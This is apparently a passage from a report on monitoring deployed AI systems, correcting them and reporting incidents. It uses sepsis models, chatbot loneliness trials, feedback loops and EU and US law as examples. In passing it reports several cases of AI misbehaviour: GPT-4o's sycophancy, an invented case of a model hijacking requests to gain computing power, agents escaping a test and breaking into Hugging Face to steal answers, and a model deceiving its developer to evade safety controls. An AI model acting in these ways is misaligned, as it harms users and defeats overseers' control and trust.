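Worse, the index can stay flat while the system fails. Suppose the courier starts marking parcels as delivered when they reach a local depot. Customers ask the same questions in the same proportions, but the agent now refuses refunds to people who never got their goods. To catch this, the team has to compare the agent's decisions with what happened to the parcels, which it may learn weeks later or never. Researchers quoted by Rao and colleagues say the correct answers needed for such checks are often delayed, costly or unavailable.

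The grader can drift as well. Dobi and colleagues found double-digit differences between language models in the share of violations they caught. A team that switches graders could mistake the resulting change in its measurements for an improvement in its product. Pinterest uses the same version of the grader where it can and rechecks it against examples labelled by experts.

### The Epic sepsis model

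Sepsis, a severe reaction to infection, is a leading cause of death in hospitals, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies software to more than half of US hospitals and health systems, released a model that scored each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83, meaning that the model would score a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than one without it 76% to 83% of the time. Guessing would do so 50% of the time.

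Researchers at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 stays at their hospital and reported a figure of 0.63 in 2021. The model raised alerts in 18% of stays but missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, so staff would have had to examine eight flagged patients to find one case.

The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains the gap. Epic used billing codes to decide who had sepsis and dated its onset from when a clinician acted, so the model partly learned to predict what doctors already suspected. It even used antibiotics as an input. The Michigan team ignored any score that came after a clinician had intervened. PHASE, the hazard analysis guide, describes the same problem in its example of a sepsis model for premature babies.

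The Michigan study does not show that Epic's model got worse in use, although people often cite the case as an example of that. Epic's definition of success differed from the hospital's from the start, so watching for drift would have found nothing. Comparing alerts with a better record of who fell ill, and when, revealed the mismatch.

Other hospitals got such different results that a single national figure would have been little use to any of them. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) gives a range from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions.

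In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model that hospitals can tune on their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems that had switched to it. The old version kept running silently, which allowed a direct comparison.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
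|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis (alarm set to catch 60% of cases) | 7–14% | 13–26% |

The new version is clearly better, but the score threshold that caught 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. A hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many cases or overwhelm its staff with alerts. Even with the right threshold, staff would get 21 to 35 alerts for each case that developed within 12 hours.

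A feedback loop may also have affected these results. The study identified sepsis partly by whether doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert can prompt those orders. Sepsis rates stayed close to their historical levels, so the effect was probably small. The study did not test whether the model saves lives.

By August 2025, four years after the Michigan result, 731 hospitals were using the second version, but more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first.

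### Finding new uses

Clustering can show developers what people use a system for without anyone having to guess the uses in advance. For example, the makers of a homework tutor might discover a group of conversations about chest pains. Software turns each conversation into a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar conversations, and then uses those lists to sort the conversations into groups. Clio, a tool Anthropic built for its Claude models, does this and has Claude label each group.

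When developers choose the number of clusters, they have to balance detecting rare uses against protecting privacy. If a developer sorts a million conversations into 1,000 clusters, each holds 1,000 on average, and a dangerous use that occurs 50 times will probably be hidden in a larger one. Smaller clusters would reveal it, but a label that describes only a few conversations could identify the people in them. The computer does most of the sorting, so the main work left for people is deciding which clusters matter.

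A cluster also doesn't show why people asked. The questions about chest pains might come from frightened teenagers or from a biology class. The paper on Clio, as Rao and colleagues quote it, acknowledges that the tool cannot determine what users intend or show the full effects on society. The refund agent's chats would form an ordinary cluster about late parcels, and the sellers would not appear in it.

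### Hearing from the people affected

*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) proposes permanent channels through which anyone affected by a particular system can report a bad experience. Somebody would then look for patterns across the reports and act on them. Dai, Raji and colleagues know of no public channel of this kind in mainstream use for AI.

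Officials who run the American system for reporting vaccine side effects look for problems that people report more often than the normal rate of the illness would predict, such as inflammation of the heart muscle after a COVID-19 vaccine, and then investigate. Hospital staff could similarly report mistakes by an AI tool that writes up appointments. A run of reports might show a pattern that a single error would not, such as frequent mistakes about medicines that patients take on a schedule.

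Complaints on social media already reveal some side effects. They helped OpenAI notice that a GPT-4o update had made the model sycophantic, a fault that was widespread and made for funny screenshots. A dull fault that affects only a few people would get much less attention. People may also not complain about an effect they enjoy, such as flattery.

User reports are a poor guide to how common a problem is. At Pinterest, the measured share of views that went to rule-breaking posts correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports. Comparing groups by their reports can also mislead. Suppose rural sellers make up 10% of the sellers on a marketplace but send 40% of the complaints about suspensions by its AI agent. The agent may be treating them badly, or they may be six times as willing to complain as other sellers. The marketplace can check by comparing the two groups' suspension rates, which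 it might never have thought to do without the complaints.

Workshop participants warned that people tend to ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy. The seller would not see a survey in the customer's chat. A better place for a report button is the notice that she has lost her shop, with an option to describe what happened in her own words. She could then disclose only what she chooses, but someone would have to read what she writes.

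### Who can see what

An effect may be visible in one organisation's records while its cause is in another's. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, set out the usual levels of access. Internal teams can inspect everything, regulators and trusted auditors get part of it and sometimes more, and outside researchers and users see only what the system produces. For the refund agent, this might work out as follows:

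| Who | What they can see | What they would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the underlying model | The model, its training and requests to its servers | What happens to the sellers |
| Marketplace | Chats, refunds and suspensions | Whether the same fault affects other companies |
| Regulator | Records it has the power to demand and the staff to read | Anything it doesn't know to ask for |
| Outside researcher | Answers to test questions | Real chats and their results |
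| Seller | Her own suspension | The agent's part in it |

The marketplace is best placed to find the problem, but only if someone connects the refund records with the suspensions. In *Position*, a 2024 paper, Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop want governments to do this on a larger scale by linking data on how people use AI with data on incidents and their effects. This would help with harms that involve several companies, but linked records also make it easier to identify individuals. Contracts and privacy law can also prevent companies from sharing their logs.

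Outside researchers can work with public collections of chats such as WildChat. A developer could also let them study current use without exposing private chats by running their analyses on its own servers and releasing only the totals. This would not work for a model with published weights, since its developer may have no records of how people use it. Employers have the same problem on a smaller scale when staff use AI through personal accounts.

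### What gets in the way

The NIST workshops and review found several obstacles to monitoring, including a lack of agreed methods. Participants said it was often unclear what to monitor, how much a measurement could change before it became a concern, and how to respond when it did. The right measurements also depend on the use, so a monitoring tool built for refunds may be little help in a hospital.

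Scattered logs make problems slow to trace. The refund agent's chats might be stored by the model's host, its payments by a bank and its suspensions in a separate database, with no shared reference number. Finding out why one shop closed could take a day of manual work. Longer tasks by AI agents are especially expensive to monitor. Participants also had trouble hiring people who could do this monitoring, and one described waiting months for permission to run even low-risk studies with people.

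Incentives can also discourage monitoring. Customers may not pay extra for it, and a company that finds harm and publishes it may help its competitors or attract a lawsuit. Rao and colleagues report what participants and papers said, so their work cannot show how many companies face each obstacle. But incentives look like the most serious obstacle, because a company that wants to monitor its system can usually make progress on the others. Pinterest, for example, has run its measurements daily for more than a year without waiting for a standard.

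One participant asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" At Pinterest, a large enough weekly change automatically alerts an on-call staff member. For the refund agent, a jump in suspended shops should alert someone who can put every refund back under human approval the same day.

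## Measuring slow and indirect effects

A jump in the number of suspended shops is visible within days, but other side effects build up over months and can't be seen in any single output. Pupils who use a homework tutor every evening may slowly lose the ability to solve problems alone, even if all the tutor's answers are correct. If patients ask a chatbot instead of ringing a clinic, the clinic may employ fewer nurses, so that people who have never used the chatbot wait longer on the phone. To detect such effects, a team has to measure people and institutions as well as outputs, and estimate what would have happened without the system.

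The first step is to turn a vague worry into something observable. Schwartz, Westling and colleagues (2027), in *CIRCLE*, give the hypothetical example of a school introducing a classroom chatbot. Teachers and school leaders say they fear over-reliance. Evaluators translate this fear into behaviour they can watch for, such as teachers checking material less often or leaving decisions to the chatbot, and then follow the effects on teaching and learning over time. This gives the school something to measure before the chatbot arrives, when it can still record a baseline.

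### When a model changes its own data

Merton observed that a public prediction can change the behaviour it concerns. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) gives the example of an epidemic forecast, which can prompt public health measures that slow the disease. Machine-learning researchers call this performative prediction. The model changes the distribution of the data on which its developer later tests and retrains it.

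Let θ stand for a model's settings, D(θ) for the data that appear once that model is in use, and ℓ(z; θ) for its error on a case z. *Performative Prediction* (2020) defines a stable model as one that has the lowest average error on the data it produces:

θ_stable = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) over cases from D(θ_stable)

Retraining a stable model on the data its deployment produces gives the same model. A different model might still be better, because deploying it might produce different data on which it makes smaller errors.

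Developers often release a model, collect new data, retrain and release again. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives conditions under which this cycle always settles on one stable model. The error must rise steeply enough on either side of its minimum to leave one clear best model, and small changes in the model or data must have only limited effects on the slope of the error. People's response to a new model must also be weak enough:

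ε < γ/β

Here ε measures how far the data move when the model changes, γ how sharply the error curves, and β how strongly the error's slope responds to changes. If a condition fails, the cycle is not guaranteed to settle, though it still may.

Suppose a navigation app forecasts the delay on a shortcut, and drivers avoid the shortcut when the forecast is long. The real delay is 20 minutes minus half the forecast. A forecast of 4 minutes attracts so many drivers that the delay is 18 minutes. After retraining, the app forecasts 18 minutes, and the delay falls to 11. Further rounds of retraining produce delays of 14.5 and then 12.75 minutes, and the delay approaches about 13.3 minutes, where it equals the forecast.

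If drivers respond three times as strongly, a forecast of 8 minutes would match the resulting delay, but the app may never reach that forecast. If it starts at 7 minutes and uses each delay as the next forecast, the delays are 9.5, 5.75, 11.4 and 2.9 minutes, each further from 8 than the last. With squared error, γ/β is 1 in this example, so a response of 0.5 meets the condition but 1.5 does not.

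Keeping old data can help. If the app averages its previous forecast with the latest delay, its forecasts from the same starting point are 8.25, 7.94 and 8.02. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) proves that retraining on data from earlier rounds can reach a stable model in a broader class of problems. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) places no restriction on how the data respond to the model, but its solution is a stable mixture of models, from which the developer draws one at random.

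### Two districts with equal crime

A stable model can be accurate and still do harm. Suppose districts A and B have the same amount of crime, but old records list 52 crimes in A and 48 in B. Each month, software sends all ten of the city's patrols to the district with more recorded crime. Each patrol records five crimes a month, and nobody records crime where there are no patrols.

| After month | Recorded in A | Recorded in B | A's share |
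|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52 | 48 | 52% |
| 1 | 102 | 48 | 68% |
| 2 | 152 | 48 | 76% |
| 3 | 202 | 48 | 81% |
| 12 | 652 | 48 | 93% |

Each month, the software correctly predicts that the next month's recorded crimes will be in A, and retraining it changes nothing. But if the original records had listed three fewer crimes in A and three more in B, every patrol would have gone to B instead.

Splitting the patrols in proportion to the records is less extreme, but it doesn't correct the original error. A gets 5.2 patrols, which record 26 of the month's 50 crimes, so its share stays at 52%. This method can also exaggerate a small real difference in crime. If A has 10% more crime and the software uses only the previous month's records, A's share of patrols rises from 52% to 77% in a year and 91% in two. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, 2017) uses a mathematical model to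 link the severity of the loop to the difference in crime rates.

Reports from residents weaken the loop because they don't depend on patrols. If residents of each district report 20 crimes a month, district A has 76% of the records at the end of the first year instead of 93%. That is still far from half. Ensign also found that such reports reduce the runaway effect but don't remove it.

To break the loop, the city needs to count crimes per patrol and keep sending some patrols to places the software would not choose. A single patrol in B would record five crimes, the same as each patrol in A, so the districts would look equal. A survey of crime victims would provide a separate check, since residents who distrust the police may not call them.

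### Why an A/B test can miss the effect

Most A/B tests are too short to reveal slow effects. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) altered a language model's internal activity to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. They had 2,028 British adults each talk to one version every weekday for four weeks. In the first session, people rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Over the same month, users of the warmer versions felt sadder when conversations ended, by about 6 points on average. A one-day test would have overstated the warmer versions' appeal and missed the growing attachment.

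These tests also tend to measure approval, which can favour a harmful product, as OpenAI found with its GPT-4o update. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people try three unlabelled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. In a separate three-week trial, people who used a sycophantic chatbot became less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than people who used a neutral one.

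Even a longer test with better questions can mislead if the people who have the AI tool affect the results of those who don't. Suppose 1,000 people compete for 100 job interviews, and half of them get an AI tool that improves their applications. In the test, they win 60 interviews and the others win 40, a 50% advantage. Once everybody has the tool, there are still only 100 interviews, so the average applicant's chances are no better than before anyone had it.

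These effects between groups, called spillovers, can also hide harm. Suppose half of a school class gets a companion chatbot and spends 30 fewer minutes a day with friends, which leaves the other half with 20 fewer minutes. A test that compares the two halves would show a loss of only 10 minutes.

### Comparisons that can reveal it

Randomising whole schools or towns puts most of the people who affect each other in the same group. The cost is a less precise result, because pupils at one school tend to resemble each other. To find how many unconnected people would give the same precision, statisticians divide the number of participants by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each group and ρ is the share of the variation that lies between groups. For 40 schools with 100 pupils each and a ρ of 0.05:

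4,000 / (1 + 99 × 0.05) = 672

Adding more schools would therefore help much more than adding pupils at the same ones.

A developer that plans to give everyone the system can still compare early adopters with late ones. Suppose average scores on a maths test fall from 70 to 66 in schools that get an AI tutor this year, and from 68 to 67 in schools that will get it next year. The drop in the later schools suggests that scores would have fallen by one point anyway, so the tutor's estimated effect is a loss of three points.

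Comparing schools that get an AI tutor early with schools that get it later works only if both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, which is doubtful if the most eager schools sign up first. Choosing the order at random solves that problem. But the comparison ends when the later schools get the tutor, so a one-year delay is too short to detect harm that takes five years to appear.

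The outcome should also be measured outside the product. In a trial published in 2025, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave some Turkish high-school classes access to GPT-4 while they practised maths. Those students did 48% better on the practice problems than students without it, but 17% worse on a later exam taken without AI. A version designed to give hints instead of answers largely avoided the loss. The product's data would have shown only the improvement in practice.

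The evidence of lost skills among doctors is weaker. Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 on colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres. Doctors found precancerous growths in 28% of these procedures before the centres introduced an AI aid, and in 22% afterwards. Different patients or a heavier workload could explain some of the fall. Centres that had not yet adopted the aid would have provided a useful comparison.

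### Chatbots and emotional reliance

The best field evidence on a slow effect of AI concerns loneliness and emotional reliance. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab in which 981 adults used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. A companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), says the team registered its research questions in advance.

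Loneliness differed very little between the assigned conditions. People who spent more time with the chatbot ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after adjusting for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to talk, so growing loneliness could have caused the heavier use. The trial also had no group without a chatbot. Even the heaviest user averaged only 28 minutes a day, so the results are weak evidence about someone who talks to a chatbot for three hours every night.

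*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) used the same trial to study whom people would choose to talk to about personal issues. Participants could choose AI, a person, both or neither.

| Assigned topic | Would choose AI, before and after | Would choose a person, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
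| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

A ten-point shift is large for a few minutes of conversation a day, and random assignment supports the conclusion that the topic caused it. But the groups differed at the start, with 32% choosing AI in one and 20% in another. Chance would rarely produce a gap that wide, so the result depends heavily on the statistical adjustment for it. The answers also don't show whether anyone confided less in their friends.

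Later trials provide better comparisons. Kirk and colleagues compared their daily users with 1,506 people who had a single conversation, and found no discernible benefit to psychosocial health from four weeks of use. In the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, which had 1,364 participants, users of the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for users of the neutral one, a small effect of 0.2 standard deviations. Both groups spent about the same amount of time with other people, so the sycophantic chatbot seems to have changed how its users felt about that time.

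In the most direct test so far, reported in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 American ChatGPT users to stop using AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. Most used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group than in the one-day group, enough to move an average person to about the 46th percentile of loneliness. The 14-day group also saw more people in person, and some described asking family or colleagues for help they would otherwise have got from AI. Two weeks after the break ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations.

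This is good evidence that everyday use can displace human contact, but the estimate is uncertain. Participants knew which group they were in, and those in the 14-day group could earn an $80 bonus for complying, compared with less than $6 in the one-day group. About 14% of the 14-day group and 26% of the one-day group did not finish the final survey of the main trial. The analysis was designed to allow for this, but the missing participants may still have differed in ways nobody measured. Broader well-being did not change significantly. The trial randomised individuals, so it did not measure any effect on the friends who saw more of them.

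Longer studies provide weaker evidence about cause. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who kept up intensive use reported less time with others in person and lower well-being. But the second survey measured all three at once, so unhappy people may have withdrawn from others and turned to the chatbot. *Singurătatea nu se tratează cu AI*, a report in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul, describes a study that questioned more than 2,000 people every three months for a year. The study found small effects in both directions, with chatbot use predicting later loneliness and loneliness predicting later use.

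Some trials have found benefits. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) reports a fall in loneliness over a week of use, and *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) found very small gains over six weeks from an app built to improve well-being. But a chatbot can help more than doing nothing and still help less than talking to somebody. UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a two-week trial with 296 new university students. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, while texting a supportive chatbot helped no more than writing one sentence a day in a journal.

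Together, the trials support a small average effect on adults over a few weeks. They cannot show how years of use affect children, or whether use seriously harms a few people even though the average effect is small.

### Crediting a change to a system

Even a small average effect can matter across a population. Suppose AI assistants raise loneliness by 0.1 standard deviations among ten million people, scores follow a bell curve, and severe loneliness starts two standard deviations above the original average. The number of severely lonely people would rise by roughly 60,000, from about 228,000 to 287,000, but nobody could identify which cases the assistants had caused.

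The chance that AI made the difference for any one of the 287,000 would be about one in five. A court that asks whether AI more likely than not caused a particular person's severe loneliness would therefore reject every claim based on these figures alone. A claim about an individual needs other evidence, such as records of the conversations, which can be strong evidence about one case. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) cites the Senate testimony of the family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT. They described a chatbot that presented itself as closer to him than his own brother.

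It is also hard to attribute a population-level change to one company's product. Zhao and colleagues blocked 36 addresses for AI services, so their result applies to AI assistants in general, with no separate estimate for ChatGPT. Neumann and Singh compare finding the cause of a problem in a system with parts from several companies to working out which ingredient spoiled a blended soup. A regulator could still reasonably act on the combined effect, for instance by requiring every large provider to contribute data to a shared trial.

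Whether a developer should have foreseen the effect is a separate question. Großmann compares this question with negligence law, which judges an action by what was knowable at the time, and warns that judging by eventual consequences leaves no clear point at which to stop counting them. Judging developers by what was knowable protects them from hindsight, but it could also reward those who avoid looking for side effects. Song and colleagues call forecasting AI's effects on society a central goal of risk assessment, but very challenging. A fair standard would be based on what a developer could have learned with reasonable effort, including from other companies' products. By late 2026, a company releasing a warm, flattering AI companion could hardly call emotional reliance a surprise, though it could honestly say that nobody knew the effect of ten years' use.

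The system may also change the standard by which people judge it, an effect Großmann calls performative target shift. If a month of personal conversations makes people more willing to confide in AI, a later survey of users may record this change as satisfaction. Before release, the developer should write down which changes would count as harm, and later ask people who have not used the system the same survey questions.

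## Correcting a released system and reporting incidents

Detecting a side effect does no good until somebody changes the system, and the harm continues in the meantime:

total harm = harm per hour × (hours to notice + hours to decide + hours to correct)

Suppose that during a courier strike, the refund agent causes six honest sellers an hour to lose their shops. Staff notice after four hours, spend 12 more finding a manager with the authority to pause the agent, and take another eight to bring back the old system. By then 144 sellers have lost their shops. Practising the switch back to the old system until it takes one hour would cut that to 102. Instead naming a manager in advance who can decide within half an hour would cut it to 75, and would cost almost nothing.

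### What to prepare before release

A trigger is a result that starts a correction, such as 20 suspensions in a day. Where to set it depends on what the correction costs. If a correction would stop the harm, it is worth making when

chance that the alarm is real > hourly cost of the correction / hourly harm if the alarm is real

Suppose the suspensions cost sellers $30,000 an hour. Having a person review each new suspension costs $300 an hour, so it is worth starting if there is more than a 1% chance that the alarm is real. Switching off the agent costs $4,000 an hour, so it is worth doing only if that chance is above about 13%. A team that has prepared a mild correction can therefore act on much weaker evidence. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) likewise recommends a low threshold for mild responses and a high one for shutdown.

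Stopping a system should be easier than restarting it. O'Brien and colleagues note that any worker on Toyota's production line can trigger a pause. In the COVID-19 vaccine trials, a company or its independent safety board could pause a trial because one participant fell ill, but regulators reviewed the decision to restart. Similarly, anyone in seller support might be allowed to pause suspensions, while only the head of seller support could resume them. Someone on duty overnight also needs the authority to pause them.

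Restoring an earlier version of a system means restoring its instructions, filters and connections to other software, as well as the model. The restored version also has to work in the current environment. For example, if a payment service has since changed the format of its confirmations, the old agent may not recognise them and may pay customers twice. The team can check for such problems by running the old version on copies of current cases before each release.

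If people did the work before the system did, enough of them must still be available to take over again. The refund agent handles up to 2,000 chats a day. If one person can handle 50, replacing the agent takes 40 people. A marketplace that has kept only ten would leave up to 1,500 chats a day unanswered.

The team also needs a way to reach everyone affected, including sellers who never use the agent. O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to contact safety-critical customers first and agree on a fallback with them in advance. They also want contracts to allow for emergency corrections. A promise of 99.9% uptime permits less than nine hours of interruption a year, which could push a developer to restore a dangerous model too soon.

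### Corrections from mild to severe

The speeds in this table are rough, and assume that the developer has already built the controls.

| Correction | Speed | Its own side effects | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed instructions | Minutes to hours | Can alter answers to unrelated requests | The model doesn't follow them reliably |
| Filter on requests or answers | Minutes if ready, days if new | Blocks legitimate requests | Each answer looks harmless by itself |
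| Limits on use or users | Minutes | Cuts off innocent heavy users | People open new accounts, or rare uses do the damage |
| Removing a feature | Minutes to hours | Breaks work that relies on it | The fault is elsewhere |
| Rollback | Hours to a day or more | Brings back old faults | The old version has the same fault, or no longer fits its surroundings |
| Withdrawal | Minutes to switch off | Ends every good use too | Nobody has a fallback, or copies run elsewhere |

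A correction can cause the harm that a hazard analysis warned about. If the marketplace tells the agent to stop refunding late parcels during the strike, sellers keep their shops, but customers whose parcels never arrive lose their money. A filter that wrongly blocks 0.5% of a chatbot's million daily answers about medicines would turn away 5,000 people a day. Trying a correction on a few hundred recent cases first is worthwhile even in a hurry.

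Rollback can make things worse, even though the old version has a track record. Suppose the old version of a hospital chatbot gave 20 wrong doses per 100,000 answers, and the new version gives 10 but has a new feature that adds four equally serious errors. Rolling back would raise the total from 14 to 20, while removing only the feature would lower it to 10.

A team can combine corrections, making a fast one to contain the harm while working on the cause. OpenAI did this when it changed GPT-4o's instructions before rolling the model back.

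A released AI system gets harder to withdraw with time. Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta shut down its science model Galactica after three days, so few people could have come to depend on either. O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will be less willing to withdraw a model once many other products rely on it.

### What a correction leaves behind

When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users objected that it restored the older model for paying customers within days. Some had grown attached to the older model's conversational style. Replacing a model also creates work for businesses, which write and test their own instructions for a particular version. Several months' notice would help both groups, but a developer can't wait that long to correct a dangerous fault.

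Correcting the software also leaves its past decisions in place. Suppose the refund agent made 60,000 decisions before the marketplace fixed it, and charged sellers for the courier's delays in 1,400 of them. If the log records the cause of each refund, staff can find those cases and review them in about 47 hours, at two minutes each. Without that record, they would need 2,000 hours to reread all 60,000. Refunding a seller and reopening their shop may still not bring back their regular customers.

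A developer can correct only the copies it controls, so O'Brien and colleagues exclude models with published weights from their plan. A company that keeps its weights private may still have partners that run their own copies, so it needs a list of those copies and an agreement about who will switch them off. Customers can also choose not to install a fix. For example, some healthcare organisations still use Epic's first sepsis model.

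### The four-stage framework

O'Brien and colleagues adapted their plan from a guide to handling computer security incidents. It has four stages.

1. **Preparation.** The developer works out what could go wrong, sets triggers, assigns authority, agrees on fallbacks and trains staff.
2. **Monitoring and analysis.** Staff collect data from tests, users and the news, separate real incidents from false alarms, and pass serious ones to someone who can act.
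3. **Execution.** The developer judges the severity, contains the harm, fixes the cause, and alerts customers and authorities.
4. **Recovery and follow-up.** The developer tests the repaired model, decides whether to restore it, and investigates why earlier checks missed the problem.

One of their invented cases covers all four. Between one and two in the morning, about 15% of a model's answers stop matching the questions. An automatic limit cuts off everyone except a few essential users. By five, the security team has concluded that somebody is tampering with users' requests. The chief executive is asleep, so the team leader follows the written plan and shuts the model down. Later tests show that the model itself was hijacking the requests to obtain more computing power, and the company decides not to restore it.

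The framework suits sudden failures like this one. O'Brien and colleagues say they are unsure whether such corrections would work against broader social effects, which may never register as an incident. For example, a chatbot could make people slightly lonelier over a year without triggering any alert, and restoring the previous version might not help because it may well have had the same effect.

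Public evidence on what laboratories have adopted since 2023 is patchy. Brookings, an American think tank, notes that California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) requires large developers to outline their incident response systems in their published safety frameworks, but outlining a system doesn't show that it works. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that in November 2026 a panel advising the governor recommended making developers demonstrate that they can shut a model down in an emergency and allowing state officials to order a shutdown. The recommendations, which are not law, would require officials to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*.

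In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents using models still in internal testing had reached the internet during a cybersecurity test and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* says OpenAI paused some of its work on advanced models, tightened containment, expanded monitoring and slowed some training. The company therefore had ways to respond, but according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, it had detected irregular activity as early as May. This suggests that its weak point was deciding what to do after a warning.

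### Legal duties in December 2026

The United States has no federal law that generally requires AI developers to disclose dangerous behaviour before it causes concrete harm, as CNA's *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* explains. Older laws cover some cases. For example, a listed company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. Disclosure duties specific to AI come from the European Union and a few US states.

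| Rule | Who must report | Deadline | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Without undue delay | In force |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | 15 days, or less for the gravest cases | High-risk rules postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | 15 days | In force |
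| New York, RAISE Act | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | 72 hours | Starts on 1 January 2027 |

In the EU, obligations for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, according to the law firm Cooley. Providers of models that pose systemic risk must track serious incidents and report them, along with possible corrections. Under the Commission's reporting template, filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes.

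The rules for high-risk systems, such as software that decides who gets credit, are broader. Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life, under a written plan. Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents. OlarteMoure's *How to report serious AI incidents* lists what counts as serious under the Commission's draft guidance: death, serious damage to health, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, and serious damage to property or the environment.

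These duties were to start in August 2026, but the EU has postponed the obligations for high-risk systems. Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products as safety components. Articles 72 and 73 bind providers of high-risk systems, so they probably have little practical force until then.

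Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that, under the transition rules, a type of system lawfully on the market before the rules apply to it can stay there without additional obligations, as long as its design doesn't change significantly. A provider that finds a side effect in such a system may therefore prefer a small patch, even when the system needs a redesign.

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. Developers must report four kinds of "critical safety incident", which National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) summarises:

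- unauthorised access to a model's weights that results in death or injury
- loss of control of a model that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident
- a model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls

The last kind of incident counts only if it happens outside tests designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

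New York's RAISE Act shares some key definitions with California's law, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes, and has the same 24-hour rule. Its ordinary deadline is 72 hours, compared with California's 15 days. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* says the 72 hours begin once a developer has enough facts for a reasonable belief that an incident occurred, while California's 15 days run from discovery. Suppose a developer has those facts on a Monday and confirms the incident ten days later. Its New York report would be due that Thursday, but if it treated confirmation as discovery, it could take until 25 days after that Monday to report in California.

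The two state laws do not cover most of the side effects that testing misses. A flattering chatbot, a wiped virtual machine, a student's growing dependence on a tutor and the seller's lost shop would ordinarily not qualify. Even if the lost shop did qualify, the marketplace would have no duty to report it, because it only uses someone else's model. The EU's list includes violations of fundamental rights, so once the rules apply, it would cover a credit-scoring system that unlawfully discriminates.

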